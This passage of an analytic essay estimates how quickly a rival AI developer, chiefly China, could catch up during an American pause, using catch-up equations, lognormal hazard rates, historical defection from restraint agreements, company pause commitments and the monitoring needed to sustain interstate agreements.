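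Parrack also argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, in the economy or in defence. If China put half its computing power into developing models and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to run them. RAND likewise considers deployment an important part of the advantage, because companies with more computing power can serve more users, try more approaches and reinvest what they earn.

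Parrack also doubts that developing at full speed saves as much time as it seems to. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks to months because of failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace may add little time overall if it avoids such setbacks.

Parrack considers three objections, each of which bears on how far to trust the 9-to-1 ratio.

Parrack's 3.5-to-1 figure depends on China's chips staying divided among several laboratories. China might instead pool its computing power in one programme while American companies stay separate. That programme would match any American laboratory that held one ninth of America's total computing power, and the laboratory would lose its advantage in research speed.

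Export controls might also fail while the United States is slowing down. If Chinese developers obtained or rented enough foreign chips to increase their supply by half, the ratio would fall from 9:1 to 6:1.

The last objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. A leader that plans to speed up when the rival gets close needs to know how close the rival is, but the benchmark evidence leaves that uncertain by several months. Computing power helps the leader recover from misjudging the gap only if the rival has not already built the dangerous technology.

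Another drawback of using computing power to estimate λ is that it gives a ratio rather than a time. One way to convert the ratio is to calculate how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current amount. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples each year. At that rate, China would need about 19 months to increase its computing power ninefold, and a Chinese laboratory would need about 11 months to increase its own 3.5-fold. If computing power only doubled each year, the times would be 3.2 and 1.8 years. These are times to match the leader's computing power, which a follower with good algorithms may not need to do.

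### Expert judgement

The most widely used estimate of catch-up time comes from a single passage in the August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project. The project put the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, close to Epoch's measurements, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lag because it thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered. These estimates imply that China would advance at between one third and two thirds of the United States' former speed once it had nothing new to copy.

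Both figures are the project's judgement, and the post gives reasons for them but no calculation. Gan's deadline is based on this estimate, so the deadline is not independent evidence for it. The project also does not treat the year as an exact limit. It expects that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent.

The estimate of the lead had not grown by December, when Lifland (2026), writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If Fedasiuk is right that China has caught up, even less time is available. Most of these judgements draw on the same benchmarks, so an estimator should not average them as if they were independent. They are most useful for estimating things that benchmarks don't measure, such as how quickly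 a follower would progress without help.

### How capability spreads

How much a leader's work helps a follower depends on the channel through which it reaches them. Publication and released weights are the easiest channels to observe, and the history of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI described in May 2020, is an example. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier studied how other developers came to have similar models. DeepMind finished one, Gopher, about seven months after OpenAI's paper but did not announce it for another year. Meta offered researchers the weights of its own version, OPT-175B, in May 2022, nearly two years after the paper.

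Cottier found that most of these developers built on published research and added their own improvements. Their main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the right expertise. The case is old and the sums involved were small by 2026 standards, but it shows that release dates can mislead. Anyone who judged DeepMind by its announcements would have thought it was a year further behind than it was.

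Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and nobody can withdraw it. A new entrant anywhere can therefore start about four months behind the frontier on Epoch's general index. Running such a model can also be cheap. In UK AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. But using a released model is easier than building the next one, so the open-weight lag is a better guide to who can use a capability than to who could be first to build a dangerous model.

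A follower can begin distilling the leader's model as soon as it has access to it, and may keep gaining until it has learned what it can from the outputs. In a policy post on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic treats distillation and gaps in chip controls as the main ways Chinese laboratories keep up. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants stricter rules, so its account is not neutral, but the AI Futures Project gives distillation similar importance. Neither measures how many months distillation saves. If a laboratory keeps a model internal, rivals cannot distil it through public access, though they could still steal it.

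Theft could be the fastest way for a rival to catch up, because copying a finished model's weights reduces even a large lag to almost nothing. According to Parrack, leading laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state. The AI Futures Project also thinks American companies are far from that level of security, and suggests that slowing capability work while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses human experts. Benchmark trends cannot show the yearly chance of a successful theft, so an estimate of λ should include it separately.

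Staff moves are harder to measure because the know-how an engineer takes to a new employer leaves little public trace. Cottier's finding that expertise was the second-largest obstacle suggests that a few experienced people could save a follower much time. Their value probably depends on whether the new employer has enough computing power to use what they know.

Falling training costs help followers even if nobody copies anything. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, yet the newer model scored about 19 points higher on the index. Some of the saving may come from distillation, and the estimates leave out experiments that preceded the training run. Even so, a follower that cannot afford to train a model as capable as the leader's newest may soon be able to. Training costs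 would also keep falling during a pause, because chips and methods elsewhere would keep improving.

### Chip controls and the lag

Governments can try to lengthen the lag by limiting a follower's computing power. Earlier American rules restricted the export of advanced chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could still use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

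Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Licences may leave it some access, and a company lobbying against a rule has reason to stress the damage.

If the forecast is right, Moonshot's average lag would grow by less than the interval between its releases does. When a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average age is six months. If each model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the longer interval would add about three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a new release. The lag would grow further if each new model also arrived further behind the frontier,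 which is likely if Moonshot has fewer chips for experiments as well as for training.

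## Turning a lag in months into a probability per year

If the leader stopped, a rival six months behind could take longer than six months to reach the dangerous capability. The rival may slow down as it has less left to copy, and once it catches up, it still has to cover whatever distance remains. As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, what matters for a pause is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down.

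### How a follower closes the gap

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* has a simple equation for this. The follower's monthly progress is

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B),

where F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Own research gets faster as the follower's computing power grows and as better AI helps its researchers. Diffusion shrinks as the follower catches up and stops when the two are level.

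An example with constant own research shows the effect. Measure capability in months of the leader's earlier progress, and suppose that a follower is six months behind and keeping pace, so it gains one unit a month. If 0.2 of that comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, then diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month. Now the leader stops. Six months later the follower has closed about four of the six units, but its speed has fallen by more than half, and the last two units take another six months. In general the catch-up time is

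T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap when the leader stops and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Here it comes to 12.1 months.

Gan's full version lets computing power grow. In it, a follower that is six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates and solved for the diffusion share that would reconcile them, so the 12 months is an input, not a result. Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. With constant research speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight.

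Gan also keeps the lag at six months and varies where the follower's progress comes from.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Speed of own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with the leader's computing power | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The last follower needs less time than its lag to reach the leader's current level because it has more computing power now than the leader had six months ago.

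The second column can be used to check the 12-month estimate against other evidence. For that estimate to hold, the follower's own research must run at 13% of the leader's speed when both have equally good AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's computing power makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart's, which implies a figure of 53%. In Gan's table, that corresponds to a catch-up time of about seven months. Parrack's ratio reflects only computing power, and a laboratory cut off from American ideas might be slower than the ratio implies. Still, 13% and 53% are far apart, and anyone who uses both the 12-month estimate and the 1.9 ratio should explain the difference.

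To divide a real follower's progress between the two terms, an analyst has to ask which sources of progress would disappear if the leader stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning staff. This division is close to Gan's but not identical, because distillation yields less as the gap closes, while smuggled chips keep speeding up the follower's own research after the leader has stopped.

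The leader's government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing either diffusion or the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### Restraint by one country while the other races

A leader may slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, it stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. The follower's own research is so slow that the leader can stay ahead with less than 1% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

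But staying narrowly ahead does little for safety. Gan simulated several rules for the leader, with the follower racing throughout. The figures below give the chance of catastrophe, split by whose AI causes it. They assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

| Rule for the leader | Leader's AI | Follower's AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
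| 12-month pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Only older models may assist research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The last two rules make the leader's own AI safer but increase the total risk. With no follower, the ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. The total risk rises because of when the rules slow the leader. A risk ceiling causes most of its delay late in development, when the AI is most dangerous, and the follower uses those extra months to catch up. There are then two highly capable systems at once, and Gan assumes that the follower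 learns about safety at only half the leader's full-speed rate. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay over the whole period, so much of it comes while both systems are still weak.

This conflicts with the August proposal by the AI Futures Project, which favored slowing down late. The project argued that the danger is greatest then and that smarter AI can do more of the safety work. Gan's scenario leaves out the second reason, because it assumes that a month of safety research adds the same protection at every level of capability. If late research is much more productive, the ceiling would do better than it does in the table. The project noted that spending more time at lower capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. By December, Lifland was pointing readers to a newer post in which the project argued against pacing based on risk assessments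 for now.

The ranking also depends on the assumption that finishing first ends the danger from the other country. If both countries complete their programmes regardless of who finishes first, the chance of catastrophe is 99% at full speed and 94% with the 12-month pause. The slowest rule, with 0.85% for capability research, then has the lowest risk, at 67%.

Almost every input is a judgement. Most again come from the AI Futures Project, but Gan assumed how quickly the follower learns about safety and placed three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability range. The follower also keeps to a fixed path, whatever the leader does. When Gan stretched full-speed development to 36 months, the chance of catastrophe under the best unilateral pause rose from 29% to 49%, and the best time to start that pause moved from immediately to after 15 months. The percentages therefore deserve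 little weight. The explanation for why ceilings do badly is more credible, because it requires only that the leader's delay come late and that the follower keep going.

### From catch-up time to a yearly rate

To get a probability for the timing model, the estimator has to specify how uncertain the catch-up time is. A lognormal distribution is convenient because it excludes negative times and treats errors as ratios, so the true time is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. If the median is 12 months and the spread factor is 1.6, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true time is between 7.5 months (12 divided by 1.6) and 19.2 months (12 times 1.6). The median follows the AI Futures Project's judgement, but the spread factor is only illustrative.

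The chance that the rival has caught up by month t is Φ(ln(t/12) / ln 1.6), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, a built-in spreadsheet function. At six months, the value inside Φ is −1.47, so the chance is 7%.

We can turn these chances into a yearly rate by comparing, at the start and end of each period, the probability that the rival has not caught up. That probability falls from 100% to 93% in the first half-year, so the rate is −ln(0.93)/0.5, or about 0.15 a year. In the second half-year it falls from 93% to 50%, so the rate is ln(0.93/0.50)/0.5, or about 1.24 a year. The rate can exceed 1, and here it means that a rival who has not caught up by month six has a 46% chance of doing so in the next six months.

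| Length of delay | Chance that the rival has caught up | Yearly rate during the latest six months | Chance under a constant rate with the same median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 0.15 | 29% |
| 12 months | 50% | 1.24 | 50% |
| 18 months | 81% | 1.89 | 65% |

A constant yearly rate therefore overstates the risk from a short delay and understates the risk from a long one. For a six-month delay, it overstates the risk by a factor of about four.

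The choice between a constant rate and a lognormal distribution can change the decision. In the earlier example, the decider's own risk is 10% and falling at a rate of 20% a year, and the rival's risk is 20%. We assume for now that the rival crosses as soon as it catches up. Under the constant rate of 0.69 a year, waiting adds about 7 percentage points of risk a year and removes only 2, so the decider should go ahead immediately. Under the lognormal distribution, the rival adds almost no risk at first, so the decider should wait about four more months.

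The chance that the rival catches up during a short delay also depends most on the assumptions. With a spread factor of 2 instead of 1.6, the chance within six months rises from 7% to 16%. With a factor of 1.3, it is below 1%. Keeping the factor at 1.6 but lowering the median to seven months, based on Parrack's figure, raises it to 37%. An estimator who is unsure about the median should calculate the chance for each plausible value and average the results, because using a single middle value ignores the possibility that the rival is close.

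Theft is added separately, as a constant rate. If the rate of successful theft is 5% per year, the chance that the rival catches up within six months rises from 7% to 9.3%. Over 12 months it rises only from 50% to 52%, because by then the rival may well have caught up without stealing anything.

### From catching up to crossing

A rival that catches up with a halted leader still has to do whatever work the leader had remaining to reach the dangerous capability.

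In an extreme case in Gan's scenario, the leader stops as soon as AI can automate software engineering and waits for three years. The follower overtakes it during that time, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy and progresses at 13% of the leader's pace. Meanwhile, the leader's computing power has grown 64-fold, so after restarting it needs less than four months for work that would have taken it 18.

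That result depends on the same doubtful figure for the follower's own research. If the follower's research ran at 53% of the leader's speed, as Parrack's estimate implies, the follower would finish in about 28 months under Gan's equation, even without diffusion. A leader that waited three years would then lose by a wide margin.

The rival also has to choose to build the technology. Its government may fear the same catastrophe, or the rival may prefer to sell and deploy what it already has. A pause by the leader could make the rival more or less likely to go ahead. Other countries might also stop a rival that does want to go ahead, for example by cutting off its chips, sabotaging its data centres or negotiating a halt.

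Each of these steps gets a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. For a 12-month delay, suppose there is

- a 50% chance that the rival reaches the leader's frozen position,
- a 30% chance that it then covers the remaining distance before the decider crosses,
- a 70% chance that it chooses to cross once it can,
- an 80% chance that nobody stops it.

The product is 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 8.4%, which corresponds to an arrival rate λ of about 0.09 per year. Treating the 50% chance of catching up as a 50% chance of crossing would give a rate of 0.69. If the rival's crossing would be 10 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than the decider's, the year's delay adds about 0.8 percentage points of risk from the rival.

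For a six-month delay, the first factor falls to 7%. The second should fall too, since the rival would have less time left after catching up. If it falls to 10%, the product is 0.4%. For an 18-month delay, with first and second factors of 81% and 50%, the product is 23%. In this example, tripling the delay makes a rival crossing nearly 60 times as likely. The last three factors are invented to show the arithmetic, and a real estimate would need reasons for each.

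The condition "assuming the earlier steps have happened" matters because the steps are related. A rival that catches up unusually fast probably has more computing power than expected or has stolen something, and either would help it cover the remaining distance. It may also belong to a government that is determined to win and hard to stop. Estimating each step in isolation therefore tends to make the product of the probabilities too low. Splitting the steps more finely makes this worse, because each extra factor below one lowers the product unless the estimator raises the others to compensate.

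### Common errors

People often take the lag as the time available for safety work. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes companies that pause together for the length of their joint lead, which gives them six months or two months to prepare, depending on the lead. This estimate may be too pessimistic if the follower relies heavily on copying, since catching up could take twice the lag. It is slightly too optimistic if the follower has similar computing power. In Gan's equation, such a follower makes up a three-month lag in about 2.6 months, even without copying.

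The calculation should use the time by which a delay postpones dangerous capabilities, which can be shorter or longer than the delay itself. When a company postpones one activity, its other research continues. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model this sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement can also be longer than the wait a rule requires. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a 60-day wait before a company may use each new model in its own research. The waits accumulate over successive models, but research continues with the previous model, so superintelligence arrives about four months later. A 14-day wait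 delays it by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends conditional pauses, in which a company resumes training if others do not join. Some critics of a delay assume instead that the company must complete it. Suppose a company announces an 18-month pause but will resume after six months if its rival is still racing. Under the distribution above, the chance that the rival catches up before that decision is 7%, compared with 81% over the full 18 months.

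An estimator can also mistakenly count arrivals that would have happened without the delay. If a rival has a 20% chance of crossing first when the decider goes at full speed and a 26% chance when it delays, the delay adds six percentage points. In Gan's simulations, the follower's AI causes the catastrophe in 13% of cases when there is no pause and 10% when the leader pauses for 12 months, so in that scenario the pause slightly reduces the danger from the follower.

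Estimates of catch-up time also go out of date as computing power grows. If both countries paused for a year and only the follower then resumed, it would need 8.6 months to catch up with the leader instead of 12, according to Gan. After a two-year pause, it would need 5.7 months.

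## Estimating how often restraint breaks

A rival that could build the technology may choose not to, because it fears the result or has promised to wait. The earlier example of a 12-month delay assumed a 70% chance that a capable rival goes ahead, but that number was made up for illustration. Replacing it with a real estimate requires evidence on *defection*, which means going ahead despite a promise, norm or agreement to hold back. The timing model can include defection as a yearly rate, like any other hazard.

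### Many developers who could each go ahead

Suppose that five developers are able to cross, and that each has an independent 10% chance per year of deciding to. The chance that all five hold back for a year is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With N developers and a chance p for each, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten such developers, the chance that at least one breaks restraint would be 65%, and with twenty it would be 88%. Even if every developer is fairly cautious, the group as a whole can be unlikely to hold back for long.

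*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to honest disagreement. Several agents want only the common good, and each could take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one agent's error is optimistic enough, and a larger group is more likely to contain such an agent. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly acting. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

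In this model, a 10% chance per developer means the true value of crossing is below zero by about 1.3 standard deviations of the developers' errors. If shared safety tests halved those errors, each developer's chance would fall to 0.5%, and the chance for the group of five would fall from 41% to under 3%. Removing two of the five developers instead would lower the group's chance only to 27%. Better evidence would help less if developers also had a commercial reason to go ahead, since they might then proceed even when their estimate was below zero.

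A developer deciding whether to proceed is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each agent should be to allow for it. In an example where the true values of acting are spread around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, an agent with three peers should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A company that thinks its system is safe enough, while equally informed competitors hold back, should count their reluctance as evidence that it is wrong.

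The 41% assumes that developers decide independently, which they probably don't. Suppose that in four years out of five each developer has a 2.5% chance of going ahead, and that in the remaining year, after a breakthrough or a breakdown in trust, each has a 40% chance. The average is still 10%, but this correlation lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead in any year from 41% to 28% and raises the chance that three or more do from 0.9% to about 6%. The timing model depends on when the first developer goes ahead, so treating developers as independent overstates λ.

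Decisions can also persist from year to year. If each of the five developers decides again every year, the chance of at least one defection within five years is 93%. If each decides once and permanently, the chance stays at 41%, and almost all of the risk comes at the beginning. Real developers fall between these cases. A company that has held back for three years has shown some caution, but it may get a new chief executive or run short of money.

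### What past restraint suggests

The table lists five historical cases in which people who could have used a dangerous technology agreed not to. For each, it gives the time until the first known breach or, if there was none, until the restraint ended. For nuclear weapons, a breach means that a treaty member built and tested a bomb.

| Restraint | Who had to hold back | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
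| Moratorium on recombinant DNA research, July 1974 to February 1975 | 11 signatories, appealing to every laboratory in the field | 7 months | No known breach |
| Pause in research on the transmission of H5N1 bird flu, January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 signatories | 12 months | No known breach |
| Norm against heritable gene editing, from December 2015 | Any capable laboratory or fertility clinic, probably hundreds | 3 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018 |
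| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from March 1975 | Dozens of states at first, later nearly 190 | None | The Soviet Union already had a secret programme and expanded it |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from March 1970 | Dozens of states at first, later about 190 | 36.6 years | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

The two pauses that held were short, and scientists expected to resume the work. American microbiologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on safety guidelines, which it did within months. The flu researchers, who had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, announced a 60-day pause, extended it to a year and then lifted it themselves.

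The norm against heritable gene editing had no end date and covered far more people. The organisers of an international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to the practice. One scientist with modest resources, He Jiankui, went ahead anyway. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the children had been born.

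The Soviet case shows how long a breach can stay unproven. The Soviet Union had helped bring about the convention, which provided for no inspections. Western governments suspected a breach by 1979, but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than people feared. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. By the early 1980s there were about eight, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Today there are nine. Sweden, West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but didn't build one. An estimate of λ based on technical ability alone would have been far too high.

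A crude breach rate is the number of breaches divided by the total time at risk. The five cases contain three breaches in about 41 years, or 7% a year. Even if the cases were a random sample, three breaches would be compatible with any rate from about 1.5% to 21%. The result depends heavily on the nuclear treaty, which accounts for nearly all of the 41 years. Without it, there are two breaches in four and a half years, or 44% a year. If a secret weapons programme counts as a breach even when it produces no bomb, Iraq broke the nuclear treaty by the early 1980s, and the rate for all five cases is about 18% a year.

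These figures shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because they come from famous cases and leave out both proposed restraints that never began and breaches that stayed secret. An analyst who drew up the table in 1985 would have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as ten years without a proven breach, even though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

How much a developer stands to lose by holding back also matters. A biologist who observed the 1974 moratorium lost a few months of work, but a company that holds back from superintelligence might lose most of its value, and a government might fear for its security. Bostrom and colleagues describe how that kind of fear ended the physicist Joseph Rotblat's restraint. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany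 was probably working on a bomb, and his disclosure started the British programme. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, which in the timing model means that he defected because his estimate of λ was too high.

However, easier detection probably makes developers less likely to break restraint on AI than on embryo editing. He Jiankui needed a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, whereas training a leading AI model in 2026 takes large data centres that are hard to conceal. This difference will shrink if better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

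The number of actors also complicates the comparison. The 7% rate is for whole arrangements, some of which covered hundreds of laboratories or states. An AI agreement might cover only five companies, which would suggest a lower rate. But all five would be able to break the agreement and under pressure to do so, whereas most members of the nuclear treaty never seriously considered building a bomb. An estimate as far from the historical rate as 0.1% or 90% needs a special argument, but the historical rate doesn't support much more than that conclusion.

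### Company promises to pause

The best-known promise of restraint by an AI company lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which included a duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

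Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but declines to follow unilaterally. Its main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others moved ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This amounts to arguing that q exceeds r and that λ is high.

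Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying post. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate in the United States had shifted toward competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state attackers, might be impossible for one company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

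Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

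These conditions closely match the terms of the waiting condition. Anthropic promises to wait when λ is low or when the rivals' risk q is low. It makes no promise when a careless rival is close behind, which makes λ(q − r) large. That is defensible in principle, but the policy doesn't quantify how close or how careless the rival must be. The promise to delay also applies only when there is clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic may continue in doubtful cases. The company judges the evidence itself, although its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

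People disagree about whether this was a broken promise. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the change from an unconditional to a conditional commitment was massive, because Anthropic could have made the commitment conditional on other companies from the start. But Anthropic made the change openly and said that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. It also delayed a training run in November 2026, although no such promise required it to. The rate at which companies withdraw promises therefore doesn't measure how often they abandon restraint.

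One withdrawal in 29 months gives a rate of about 0.4 a year, but this estimate is nearly worthless because it comes from a single case chosen for its outcome. The timing is more informative. Anthropic kept the commitment while the required safeguards were manageable and dropped it before the harder ones were due. A promise that has been easy to keep for several years gives little evidence that it will be kept once it becomes hard. The yearly risk of defection should therefore be low at first and rise as the technology gets closer.

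Other companies had earlier written exceptions into their frameworks that depended on what rivals did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

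Clauses like these make each company's decision depend on the others'. In the example of five developers, the chance that all five independently go ahead in the same year is one in 100,000. If any one developer going ahead led all the others to follow, the chance would be 41%. The true figure would be lower than 41%, since OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent an automatic response. The clauses shorten the time between the first careless release and widespread careless release, though they do not in themselves make the first defection more likely.

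### What an agreement between states has to pay for

States can inspect each other and threaten to respond, which companies mostly cannot do. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when inspections and threats would be enough to sustain a pause between two countries. In the model, both would rather pause together than race, but each would do best by advancing secretly while the other waits. The payoffs in the main example are 3.2 for a secret advance that nobody answers, 2.5 for a pause both observe, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances.

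Monitoring works like a hazard. Inspectors discover a secret advance at a rate of m findings per month. The country that has kept its word can then restart its own programme, provided that it learns of the breach within its *response window*, w, which is the time before the cheat catches up. The chance that nobody discovers the advance in time is e^(−mw). Cheating is unattractive as long as

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

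which holds when the chance of escaping discovery is at most 68%. A 32% chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter a country with these payoffs. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, that takes 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also costs money, and each country will spend no more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the example, this limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month, so deterrence fails if the response window is shorter than 6.9 months.

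The window shrinks during the pause, even if neither country gains on the other, because growing computing power shortens the follower's catch-up time. It falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause.

The month depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
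|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

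The last two rows matter because the 81% is doubtful. Parrack's estimate of research speeds implied a catch-up time of about seven months, barely above the 6.9 months the agreement needs on its first day. If Parrack is right, the two countries would need cheaper monitoring to have an agreement at all.

Whether a pause holds also depends on how dangerous the two governments think a race would be, and greater danger can make a pause harder to sustain. Gan's payoffs use a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. With the 80% from the simulations instead, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. After six months of safety research the threat becomes credible, but the pause can be sustained only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario where the chance of catastrophe in a race is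 28%, cooperation is worth so little that the pause can be sustained for only a few days.

In Gan's result, "supportable" means that two governments with these payoffs could keep the agreement if each expected the other to. Racing remains possible throughout, and a government may misjudge its chances, so λ need not be zero until month 18.9 or high afterwards. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start would catch only about half of such attempts in time. An estimator should therefore multiply the rate of attempts by the chance that nobody responds in time.

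A simpler calculation in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes agreements look less likely to break. It assumes that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. A state would then defect only if it thought doing so gave it at least a 74% chance of winning. This threshold follows if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, since 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.74 is about 1, the value of cooperating. But if a government thought winning was worth three times as much as cooperating, a 37% chance would be enough. If the risk of catastrophe were much higher, states might not need an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) identifies conditions under which each state would pause out of self-interest even if its rival kept racing.

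### How agreements end

Many arms agreements have ended without a secret breach. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had guided its missile defence policy for more than two decades. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, 2026). Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* still ranks legally binding treaties as the most stable form of arms control, because governments find them comparatively hard to leave.

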